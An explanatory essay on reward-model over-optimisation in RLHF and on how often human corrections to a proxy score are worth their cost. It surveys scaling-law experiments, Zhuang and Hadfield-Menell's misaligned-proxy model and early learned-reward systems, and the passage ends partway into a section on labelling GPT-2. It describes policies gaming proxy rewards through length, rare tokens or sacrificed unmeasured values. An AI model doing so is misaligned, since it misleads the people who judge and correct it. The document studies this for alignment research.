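# How often humans need to correct a system that optimises a proxy, and what the corrections cost

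## Proxy scores, over-optimisation and human correction

Over-optimisation happens when developers train an AI system too hard on a score that only approximates what they want. In people's judgement, the system first gets better and then gets worse, while the score keeps rising throughout. This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It matters in chatbot training because chatbots learn much of their manner from a second model's estimate of which answers people would prefer.

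One remedy is to have people judge the system's current outputs partway through training, then rebuild the score from the new judgements. Researchers call this iterated or online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), relabelling, or refitting the reward model, depending on which part they mean. "Re-anchoring" is only a descriptive term here, though the word occasionally appears in the literature. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) says that learned verifiers must be re-anchored to a checker that no output can fool, such as the kernel of a proof assistant. Each correction costs something, but without corrections the score diverges from human judgement, so the practical problem is how often to make them.

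### One round of training on human preferences

Suppose a user asks a chatbot the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The chatbot is a language model, which people who train such models call the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws one. On one draw it answers "A sponge", and on another it describes a pipe that has trouble staying full. A person who sees both answers picks the sponge. That choice is a label, which is one judgement about which of two outputs is better. The true score of an answer is how good people would find it if they read it. People cannot read every answer in a training run, so developers fit a reward model to a limited number of labels and train the policy on the reward model's output, called the proxy score.

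InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3, is the template for the procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts, which gave the starting policy. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict their preferences. Finally, the team used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to adjust the policy, in many small updates, towards answers with higher proxy scores. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

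A round is one pass through labelling, reward modelling and policy training. Ouyang and colleagues note that rounds can repeat indefinitely, each time with new labels on the current best policy's answers. They did little of this themselves, since most of their comparisons came from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is then

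P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

If the sponge scores 1.2 and the pipe 0.2 (invented numbers), the formula gives the sponge a 73% chance of winning. With a gap of 2, the chance would be 88%. Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible.

The policy step usually has a brake on it. In the notation of *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), slightly simplified, training maximises the average of

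r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting model. For each answer drawn from the trained policy, we take the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the starting model, then average over many answers. An answer that has become twenty times more likely contributes about 3 nats, the unit of the measure. The number β sets how much the proxy score must rise to offset the penalty for each additional nat.

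### How the true score rises and falls

Plotting over-optimisation requires the true score at many points in many training runs, and paying people to provide it would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the truth, and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher score. They held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. No people judged answers in these runs, so "true score" in this experiment, as in much of the controlled work since, means the score from a larger model.

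They optimised the proxy score in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The resulting KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for 1,000 draws and 10 for 60,000. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

The riddle is one of their prompts. With a small proxy (12 million parameters), the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90 and its gold score −0.34. (Single prompts jump about. The best of 30,000, a stiff little definition of a pothole, did well on both.)

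Averaged over many prompts, the jumps cancel and two smooth curves appear. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's true score to zero. Then

best-of-n: true score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted for each method and proxy. Roughly, a governs the early gain and b how fast over-optimisation eats into it. They settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held, and that is better evidence than any fit after the fact. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. They picked it from several candidates, and its slope at d = 0 is infinite, so it cannot be right near the start.

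Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the true score is a·d − b·d² and its slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). The score there is a²/(4b), and the gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, twice as far out. (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The score there is b times that distance, and the gain falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

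With reinforcement learning and the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.3, the true score peaks at about 3.1, when d = exp(2.33) ≈ 10.3 and the KL divergence is about 106 nats. The score falls to 2.0 at d = 20 and to zero near d = 28, or about 786 nats, where the policy is no better than the model that training started from. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, though. Whatever a and b are, the policy keeps 92% of the best gain at twice the peak's KL divergence and 61% at four times.

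The peak moves outwards as the proxy grows, because b shrinks steadily, while a hardly changes for reinforcement learning. More labels also help, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. In a test of only two policy sizes, size made almost no difference to where the peak lay. Nats are not comparable across methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of them than best-of-n does.

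These models are of GPT-3's generation and the fitted numbers are out of date, but later work has found the same shape. Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced it in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using openly available models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They also ran a version with a quarter of the labels deliberately flipped, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, if GPT-4's verdicts serve as the true score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the proxy score comes from a written list of criteria, the true score on medical questions from outside the training set peaked at 31.2% near training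 step 240 and then slipped, while the proxy kept rising to 72%.

Gao and colleagues point out that a gold model cannot show the gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want. Gold and proxy models may also share mistakes that a person would catch. Both limitations probably make the proxy look better than it is. Gao and colleagues also expected the fitted curves to break down for policies that could deliberately manipulate their reward model, which the policies they studied could not do.

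### Why a fixed reward model fails

Part of the shortfall comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, and both the true score and the error are normally distributed. Picking the answers with the highest proxy scores then favours both better answers and lucky errors. The share of the apparent gain that is real is Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)), or half when the variances are equal. Noise of this kind slows the rise in the true score but can't make it fall, so the falling part of the curve must have another cause.

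Gao and colleagues attribute over-optimisation mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those that were labelled. Developers train the reward model on labelled answers from an earlier policy. Among those answers, longer ones may tend to be better, so the reward model gives them higher scores. Training then makes the policy's answers longer, until they are longer than any the labellers compared. At that point, extra length no longer improves the answers but still raises their scores.

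Every learned model makes errors on unfamiliar inputs. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) attributes the reward model's errors to the small number of labels relative to the enormous space of possible texts. Optimisation makes these errors worse than ordinary test error. A random sample of new answers would include some that the reward model overrates and some that it underrates, but the policy moves towards answers with high proxy scores, including those scored high by mistake. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account, in which strong optimisation pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where surface features dominate the score.

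*Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an over-optimised policy scores well on new prompts because the proxy used to score it is inaccurate. Lambert's examples of over-optimisation are wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than shorter ones, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

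More labels of the old kind help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger experiment similar to the 2022 one, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best true score they could reach grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Plain log M fits nearly as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but both grow slowly. In their theory, the KL divergence that a policy can usefully reach grows like log M, so each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many labels. All their comparisons were between answers from one fixed model. They leave to future work the case where labelling follows the policy as it changes, as it does in a correction.

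### What a correction adds that a KL penalty does not

In a correction, people label the kind of answers the policy now produces. If those answers have grown too long, labellers compare them with somewhat shorter ones and pick the shorter. The reward model, refitted to these labels, stops adding points for length, and training can continue. The fix only holds for answers similar to those labelled, so as training changes the policy further, people eventually have to correct it again.

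A KL penalty works differently. It keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model met in its own training, which is one of the two purposes that *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives for it. That limits the damage, but it adds no information about what people want. The exact solution of the penalised objective makes this plain. The best policy gives answer y a probability proportional to

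(probability of y under the starting model) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

and nothing enters that expression except the starting model, the existing reward model and β. Where the reward model is wrong, the penalised policy errs in the same direction, only by less.

Gao and colleagues tried penalties of several strengths and found that the true score depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Lambert holds that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, but Gao and colleagues' 2022 measurements show no such benefit.

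*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) observes that the penalty holding the policy back also limits its room to explore and improve. In the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues, a penalty strong enough to remove over-optimisation by itself reduced performance considerably. A penalty one-twentieth as strong was enough when they combined it with an ensemble of five reward models trained on the same labels. The policy's reward was either the lowest of the five scores or a score reduced where the models disagreed. Because an ensemble makes better use of existing labels, a developer with a fixed stock of them should probably try one first, although it cannot supply judgements that people have not made.

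### When to correct, and what it costs

The simplest schedule is to collect labels once, before the policy trains, and never again. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, call this offline RLHF. Correcting at fixed intervals is periodic RLHF in their terms: they gather a set number of labels on the latest policy's answers, refit the reward model to everything collected so far, retrain the policy, and start over. Continuous correction, or online RLHF, adjusts the reward model and the policy a little after every small batch of labels, 64 comparisons in their case. (Their labeller was simulated too, by a large reward model that had learned from real human choices.)

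A developer can also wait to correct the proxy until a check fails. In one protocol from *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), the policy trains for 50 steps, and then an expert scores 100 of its answers. The experiments used a stronger language model as the expert instead of a person. If the expert's scores have dropped by a standard deviation or more since the last check, Ye and Benton stop training and rebuild the proxy. Otherwise, training continues for another 50 steps.

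Correction relies on human judgements, each of which takes money and attention. Annotators disagree so often that it takes many labels to establish a preference. Checks also use judgements, and can take most of them. In the protocol just described, Ye and Benton used most of their expert scores to watch for over-optimisation and to choose between candidate proxies.

In the periodic schedule, Asghari and colleagues retrain both the reward model and the policy from scratch each time. They note that shorter periods improve results but mean training more models, until the approach becomes "computationally onerous". Continuous updating avoids the restarts but requires labels throughout the run.

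Labelling also takes time, during which the training run either waits or continues against an outdated reward model. Ye and Benton checked as often as they did because they found over-optimisation difficult to reverse once it had occurred. The curves above suggest that a short delay would do little harm, since a policy that overshoots its peak a little loses only a little. But Gao and colleagues never tried to bring a policy back from beyond its peak, so their curves don't show how much is lost by correcting late.

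## A mathematical model of how often to correct

Experiments show where one policy peaks against one proxy. Working out how often corrections are needed in general requires a model that includes the interval between corrections. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides one, without neural networks or labels. Its proxy fails because it omits things that people value, whereas a reward model fails mostly by misjudging unfamiliar answers. In both cases, optimisation helps for a while and then does harm.

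### A proxy that leaves things out

In the model, a human can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI system. The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that the human values. Utility, U(s), corresponds to the true score and rises with every attribute. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are fully used, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

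The human cannot write down all L attributes, so the proxy includes only J of them. The robot gradually raises the proxy score, moving through states that the constraint allows, until the score can go no higher. Lowering the omitted attributes doesn't reduce the score, and it frees resources for the included ones. If the process converges, every omitted attribute reaches its minimum (Theorem 1).

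That may not matter, because the human can still come out ahead if the floors are tolerable. Theorem 2 describes when the outcome is bad. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. Then, for any u, however low, and any fixed proxy the human chooses, the robot eventually drives utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

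Because the set of tolerable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can take a little more from an attribute the proxy omits and use it to increase one the proxy includes. This raises the proxy score further, so the best proxy scores lie outside the tolerable set. The proof holds for any optimisation method and any choice of attributes.

Compactness is also necessary. Suppose utility is the sum of two attributes and the constraint caps that same sum at 10. The robot can then trade one attribute for the other for ever without reducing utility. Over-optimisation needs trades that get worse as they go on, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture this with the sensitivity of an attribute, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

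sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Sensitivity typically falls as an attribute grows, because people care less about further gains or because further gains take more resources. If it falls towards zero for every attribute, the compactness condition holds, given some technical restrictions on U and C.

### Letting the human change the proxy

In the interactive version, the human looks at the state after each correction interval of δ units of time, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

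Without further assumptions, the human gains nothing from this in the worst case (Proposition 3). A robot could add a tiny amount ε to a mentioned attribute while destroying 1/ε of an omitted one. The proxy score would still rise, but if ε were small enough, the damage would outweigh the gain no matter how soon the human checked. The human can't guarantee a gain above zero, and can guarantee zero only by switching the robot off at once.

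Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying, and they rule out pure waste by assuming that the robot is efficient, meaning that it changes no attribute more than its gain in proxy score requires. The robot may still reduce an attribute that the proxy omits, but all the resources this frees go to the attributes that the proxy includes.

If the robot is efficient, the human can choose a proxy that works near the current state. In Theorem 3, the human mentions the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and scores them by true utility, with all other attributes fixed at their current values in the formula. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficient change that raises this proxy score also raises utility, because it moves resources to where they produce more utility. This gain is proportional to the distance moved. Sensitivities change along the way, which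 introduces an error, but the error grows with the square of the distance, so the gain is larger over a short enough distance.

Proposition 4 turns this into a condition on how often to check. If the robot's speed never exceeds v, it moves at most v·δ between two checks, and improvement is guaranteed as long as moving that distance keeps it inside the safe neighbourhood. A robot that works twice as fast needs to be checked twice as often. For the same reason, it makes sense to measure the interval between corrections in training by the amount of optimisation rather than by elapsed time.

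The guarantee requires a lot of the human, who has to see the whole state and know the sensitivities and how quickly they change. The robot must also leave the human free to change the proxy. The procedure stops once the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, even if some other attribute holds resources that would do more good elsewhere.

To reach the best possible state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot can hold every attribute omitted from the proxy constant. The human then includes the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, lets the robot trade one against the other, and repeats. This converges to the human's optimum (Proposition 5). A long interval between corrections then causes delay but no harm, because any gain in the proxy score is an equal gain in utility. They concede that keeping a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant is a hard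 problem in itself.

### The recommender example in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality.

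Let revenue and engagement quality both equal a, and diversity and well-being both equal c. When all resources are in use, a² + c² = 50, and utility is 2(a + c). For illustration, let a start at 2 and rise by 0.5 per unit of time.

| Time | Revenue and engagement (a) | Diversity and well-being (c) | Proxy score (2a) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.56 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
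| 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.66 |
| 6 | 5 | 5.00 | 10 | 20.00 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 10 | 7 | 1.00 | 14 | 16.00 |

The sensitivities are 1/(2a) and 1/(2c), so resources should go to whichever pair is scarcer. At the start, revenue and engagement are scarcer, so the designers' proxy is the right one. At time 6 all four sensitivities are equal, and from then on the same proxy does harm.

Suppose the human switches the system off at the first check where the rewarded pair is no longer the scarcer one. With checks every 2 units of time, the human stops it at time 6, when utility is 20. With checks every 4 units, the rewarded pair is still the scarcer one at time 4, so the human stops the system at time 8, when utility has fallen to 19.48. If the first check comes at time 10, utility is already down to 16.00, which is below its starting value.

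The two-unit schedule stops the system exactly at the peak only because the peak is at time 6, a multiple of 2. With checks every 2.5 units, the human would let the system continue at time 5 and stop it at 7.5, with a utility of 19.73. Someone who knew the whole curve would check once, at time 6. The safe interval shrinks from 6 units at the start to 2 units at time 4, so a fixed interval that is safe at first becomes too long later. But a small overshoot loses little utility, with a loss of 0.52 in the first 2 units past the peak and 3.48 in the next 2.

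The human could also change the proxy at time 8 to reward diversity and well-being instead. If c then rises at the same speed, utility passes through 20 again and is 19.74 at time 12, after a slight overshoot in the other direction. This works because any trade in the example can be reversed.

Under Proposition 5, two proxies would be enough. The human first rewards revenue and diversity with the other two attributes held fixed, and the system brings both to 5. The human then does the same for engagement quality and well-being, which brings utility to 20. The system cannot overshoot at either step.

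The outcome in this example is less severe than the theorem allows. Utility falls no lower than 14.14 because diversity and well-being reach zero soon after time 10, and pushing them below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Arbitrarily bad outcomes require an attribute that can fall without limit and keep freeing resources as it does.

### Putting a price on each correction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no penalty for checking, so a shorter interval between checks is never worse. Adding a penalty means that checking too often can be worse. The following standard rule for scheduling inspections illustrates this, but it is not part of their paper.

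Suppose that each correction costs h and fully repairs the system. Afterwards the system loses value at a rate that starts at zero and grows as k times the time since the last correction. Over an interval δ the loss adds up to kδ²/2, so the average cost per unit of time is

h/δ + kδ/2

The first term falls as δ grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest when

δ = √(2h/k)

With h = 1 and k = 0.02, the best interval is 10, and corrections and losses each cost 0.1 per unit of time. If each correction costs four times as much, the best interval doubles to 20, and the total cost per unit of time also doubles. A system that deteriorates four times as fast needs corrections twice as often.

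The square root comes from assuming that the rate of loss grows linearly with time. Near the top of a smooth peak, like the one in the recommender example, the shortfall grows with the square of the time since the peak. If the human bears that shortfall for as long as it lasts, the best interval grows with the cube root of the cost of a correction, so quadrupling that cost lengthens the interval by only 59%.

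Nobody knows k in advance, but moderate errors in estimating it add little to the cost. An estimate four times too high or too low makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, which adds 25% to the cost. When k is very uncertain, the interval should be based on the average value of k, which depends mostly on the high values. If k is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the average is 0.1 and the best interval (with h = 1) is about 4.5. Using k = 0.01 alone would give an interval of about 14.

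A more serious weakness is the assumption that each correction fully repairs the system. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, and users who have left a recommender's community may not come back. Suppose that a correction removes only a quarter of the loss built up since the previous one and the rest is permanent. If the loss grows in a straight line, the best long-run schedule under the formula is then to correct half as often, because the permanent part accumulates at the same pace on any schedule and each correction removes only a quarter as much loss. If the loss accelerates instead, long gaps leave far more permanent damage than short ones, and the best long-run interval becomes shorter.

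If damage is both severe and irreversible, the human should not minimise an average cost, because there may be no later intervals to average over. Proposition 4 is then the better guide. The human has to check the system before it can leave the safe neighbourhood, or else slow it down.

### Schedules in the retraining literature

Operators of ordinary predictive models, such as fraud detectors, have a similar problem because their models go stale as the world changes. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) treats this as a choice, at every batch of data, between keeping the old model, which incurs a staleness cost, and retraining, which incurs a retraining cost. The total cost of a strategy is the sum of the costs incurred over all batches.

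Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the cost of retraining to the cost of the model's mistakes and derive a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Let α be the price of one retraining, measured in units of one period's prediction loss, and let m be the most that a model's loss can change if its training data are one period newer. Over N periods, the cheapest schedule has at most

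N − √(α/m)

retrainings. This is the nearest published relative of the square-root rule among these studies, but it is a ceiling and often a loose one. With 20 periods, α = 1 and m = 0.01, it allows up to 10 retrainings. If the model really does lose 0.01 for every period of age, the cheapest schedule has just one. The ceiling is most useful when it comes out below 1, because then the operator need not retrain at all.

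Regol and colleagues also explain why operators can't simply calculate how often to retrain. They usually have only a handful of past models to learn from (10 to 20 at most), they don't know how the data will shift, and they find it hard to quantify the cost of mistakes relative to the cost of retraining. Methods that retrain whenever the data have shifted ignore the cost of retraining, so they recommend it far too often when it is expensive. Regol and colleagues instead forecast how well each present or future model would perform, estimate the uncertainty, and use both to decide when to retrain. This beat the existing methods on seven classification datasets. A developer could forecast the true score in the same way during training, though there would be very little data to forecast from in the first few rounds.

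The gaps between corrections need not be equal. *The Challenger* (2025), a study of when a model trained on a new data source should replace an old one, compares evenly spaced retraining with gaps that grow by a constant factor. If every retraining costs the same, it finds that the number of retrainings grows in proportion to time with even gaps, but only with the logarithm of time with growing gaps. Over 1,000 periods, retraining every period would take 1,000 retrainings, while doubling the gap each time would take about 10. Growing gaps suit a model that keeps collecting similar data and learns less from each new batch. They suit a policy in training only if its outputs are changing increasingly slowly.

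*Predictable Forward Performance Processes* (Liang, Strub and Wang, 2023) models an automated system that trades in every period using a human expert's last assessment of the market, where each new assessment has a cost to the expert. The best interval between assessments grows with that cost, as in the square-root rule, and shrinks if uncertainty about the market rises evenly across all future periods. But if only the near future becomes more uncertain, the best interval can get longer, because the extra uncertainty hurts performance right after every assessment and makes a fresh assessment less valuable. The same could happen with human labels if the reward model is unreliable straight after refitting, in which case more labels per round may help more than more rounds.

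### When the system changes its own data

Fraud detectors go stale mostly because the world changes. In RLHF, training itself changes the policy, and therefore which outputs people judge. Performative prediction, a branch of learning theory, studies models that influence their own future data. For example, when drivers see a forecast that a route will be fast, they crowd onto it and slow it down.

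*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules for releasing model updates. Greedy deployment releases an updated model after every sample, while lazy deployment updates on many samples before each release. Both are meant to reach a stable model, which is already the best fit to the data its release produces, so retraining doesn't change it.

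With greedy deployment, the error after n releases shrinks like 1/n. Lazy deployment can achieve 1/nᵖ for any positive p, if the number of samples between releases grows like n to the power 1.1p. Ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs about 100 releases and 100 samples to reduce the error to a hundredth. With p = 2, lazy deployment needs about 10 releases but nearly 600 samples. The review *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that either schedule can be preferable, depending on what samples and releases cost. In the simulations of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, greedy deployment generally did better when the model had little influence on its data, and lazy deployment when the influence was strong.

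Both guarantees depend on that influence being weak enough. If the data change too much in response to changes in the model, repeated gradient descent can fail to settle with any choice of step sizes, even if every update uses unlimited data. More frequent correction then doesn't guarantee stability. The threshold for how weak the influence must be is based on a loss function shaped like a single smooth bowl, which large neural networks don't have, so it gives no usable number for chatbot training.

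The stable point can also move. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the total shortfall for that case. The bound for lazy deployment has two parts. One shrinks as the operator collects more samples between releases, and the other is the sum of the stable point's movements, which no number of samples reduces. Even a very large batch of labels therefore cannot make up for a long gap between releases if the target moves in the meantime.

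### Later work on fixed proxies

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human checks the system at fixed intervals. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, instead derive a rule for stopping training based on how quickly the proxy score is still rising. The rule requires an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which measures how differently the two rank policies. Training stops when the gain in proxy score, per unit of change in the policy's behaviour, falls below the sine of that angle times the steepest gain possible. The threshold is half the steepest gain if the proxy could be up to 30 degrees off, but about a tenth if it could be up to 6 degrees off, so the policy can train for longer on a better proxy.

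Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments such as grids and random mazes of states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But the rule is cautious, and stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. They suggest that the same test could show when a system needs more information about the true reward, which would make it a trigger for correction, but they leave most of that to future work. The rule stops protecting against over-optimisation if the assumed angle is too small, and estimating the angle directly takes expert judgement or some other source of truth that is hard to obtain.

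Other theory concerns how suddenly a proxy can fail. Normally distributed errors in the proxy only slow progress, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are more common than equally large values of the goal, higher proxy scores go with worse outcomes among the top-scoring options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. It finds that this makes no essential difference when large errors are rare, and it constructs a case with heavier-tailed errors where over-optimisation occurs. An estimate of k from ordinary outputs could therefore be far too low, because the errors that matter are rare there and optimisation selects for them.

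The most recent successor, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), has a more pessimistic result about fixed objectives. It considers objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy, such an objective may include everything and still be slightly wrong about it. The paper proves that the objective must contain a minimum amount of information about people's preferences for a highly capable agent to stay above a safety threshold. This minimum is a modest number of bits divided by the chance that the agent could bring about any particular outcome. In a complex world that chance is tiny, so the minimum is large.

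For example, suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, and optimising an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01. The modest number is then 2.3 bits. If the agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being able to produce any given outcome, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each label carries at most one bit, so developers would need at least 2.3 million labels before training began. The theorem assumes that learning about one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider a version where outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement stays very large. Neither version covers the messier ways in which real reward models generalise.

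As with the recommender, stopping short of full optimisation helps. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can beat doing nothing if the agent's capability is limited by the right amount. All their results concern an objective that the designer sets once, before the agent learns about its environment. They expect an agent to do better if people can keep updating the objective as they watch it act, because the designer doesn't have to get everything right in advance. They leave open when such updating can avert a catastrophe.

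## Labelling during training in the first learned-reward systems, 2017–2020

The practice of updating an objective while people watch the agent act predates these theorems. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI, at first together with DeepMind, built three systems that learned a reward from human comparisons and collected some of those comparisons during training. They tried three schedules: collecting labels gradually at a rate that fell as training went on, fitting the reward model 20 times within one run, and collecting labels in a few large batches.

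### Short clips and a falling label rate

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the built-in reward, and blacked out the score on the Atari screen. Instead, a contractor watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. The contractor could also call a tie, or click "can't tell" to exclude the pair from the data.

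Single frames would have required many more comparisons than clips, but people shown very short clips spent most of their time working out what was going on. The team therefore aimed for the shortest clip length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to length.

The agent kept playing while people labelled pairs of clips and the system refitted the reward model, so each new label could affect the agent's reward almost at once. To choose which pairs to show people, the system drew ten times as many as it needed. Three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the labels, predicted which clip in each pair a person would prefer, and the system kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

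They also slowed the labelling as training went on. In the Atari games, people first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained agent. After T million frames of training, the label rate was then roughly proportional to

5 / (T + 5)

In the Atari experiments, the labelling rate halved by 5 million frames and fell to a sixth of its initial value by 25 million. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the labels came at the start, and the rate then fell in proportion to 2/(T + 2), where T is the number of timesteps in millions. Christiano and colleagues used these schedules because they wanted a good reward model from the outset but also needed labels later, when the agent reached new situations. The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels didn't outweigh new ones.

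When the label rate falls during training, the gaps between labels grow, as in the retraining literature. Growing gaps suit a policy only if its outputs change more and more slowly. By the end of training, the Atari agents' learning step size had fallen to about three-eighths of its starting value, but their label rate had fallen to a tenth or less. The agents' policies may well have changed more between labels late in training than early on.

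Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for the same run cost about $25. With 700 human labels, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500 labels, the game-playing agent did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Q*bert. Each human-labelled result on the robots and the games comes from a single run.

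One piece of evidence about timing arose by accident. Progress on Hopper, a one-legged robot, was irregular, and Christiano and colleagues attribute this to a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule.

### Labels from the start of training only

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time. For these tests they replaced people with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. They used 700 simulated labels for each robotics task and averaged the results over five runs. For each game they used roughly 5,500 labels and averaged over three runs. In one variant, they collected all the labels at the beginning of training.

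The variant whose reward model was trained only on labels from early play performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong probably misses the ball a lot and rarely gets it past the opponent, so the reward model would have plenty of evidence about losing points and little about winning them.

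The simulated labeller made no mistakes, so human error can't explain the failure of one-off labelling. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback generally has to continue throughout learning. But this was a very harsh test, because the early labels were based on the behaviour of an agent that could barely play. A language model can already write before reinforcement learning begins, and its first outputs are much more like its later ones than the game-playing agent's were.

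### Labelling a language model as it trains

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran the comparison on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model continued passages from books, either cheerfully or with vivid description, and summarised Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers hired through Scale AI picked the best of four outputs at a time, which spread the effort of reading each prompt over more outputs.

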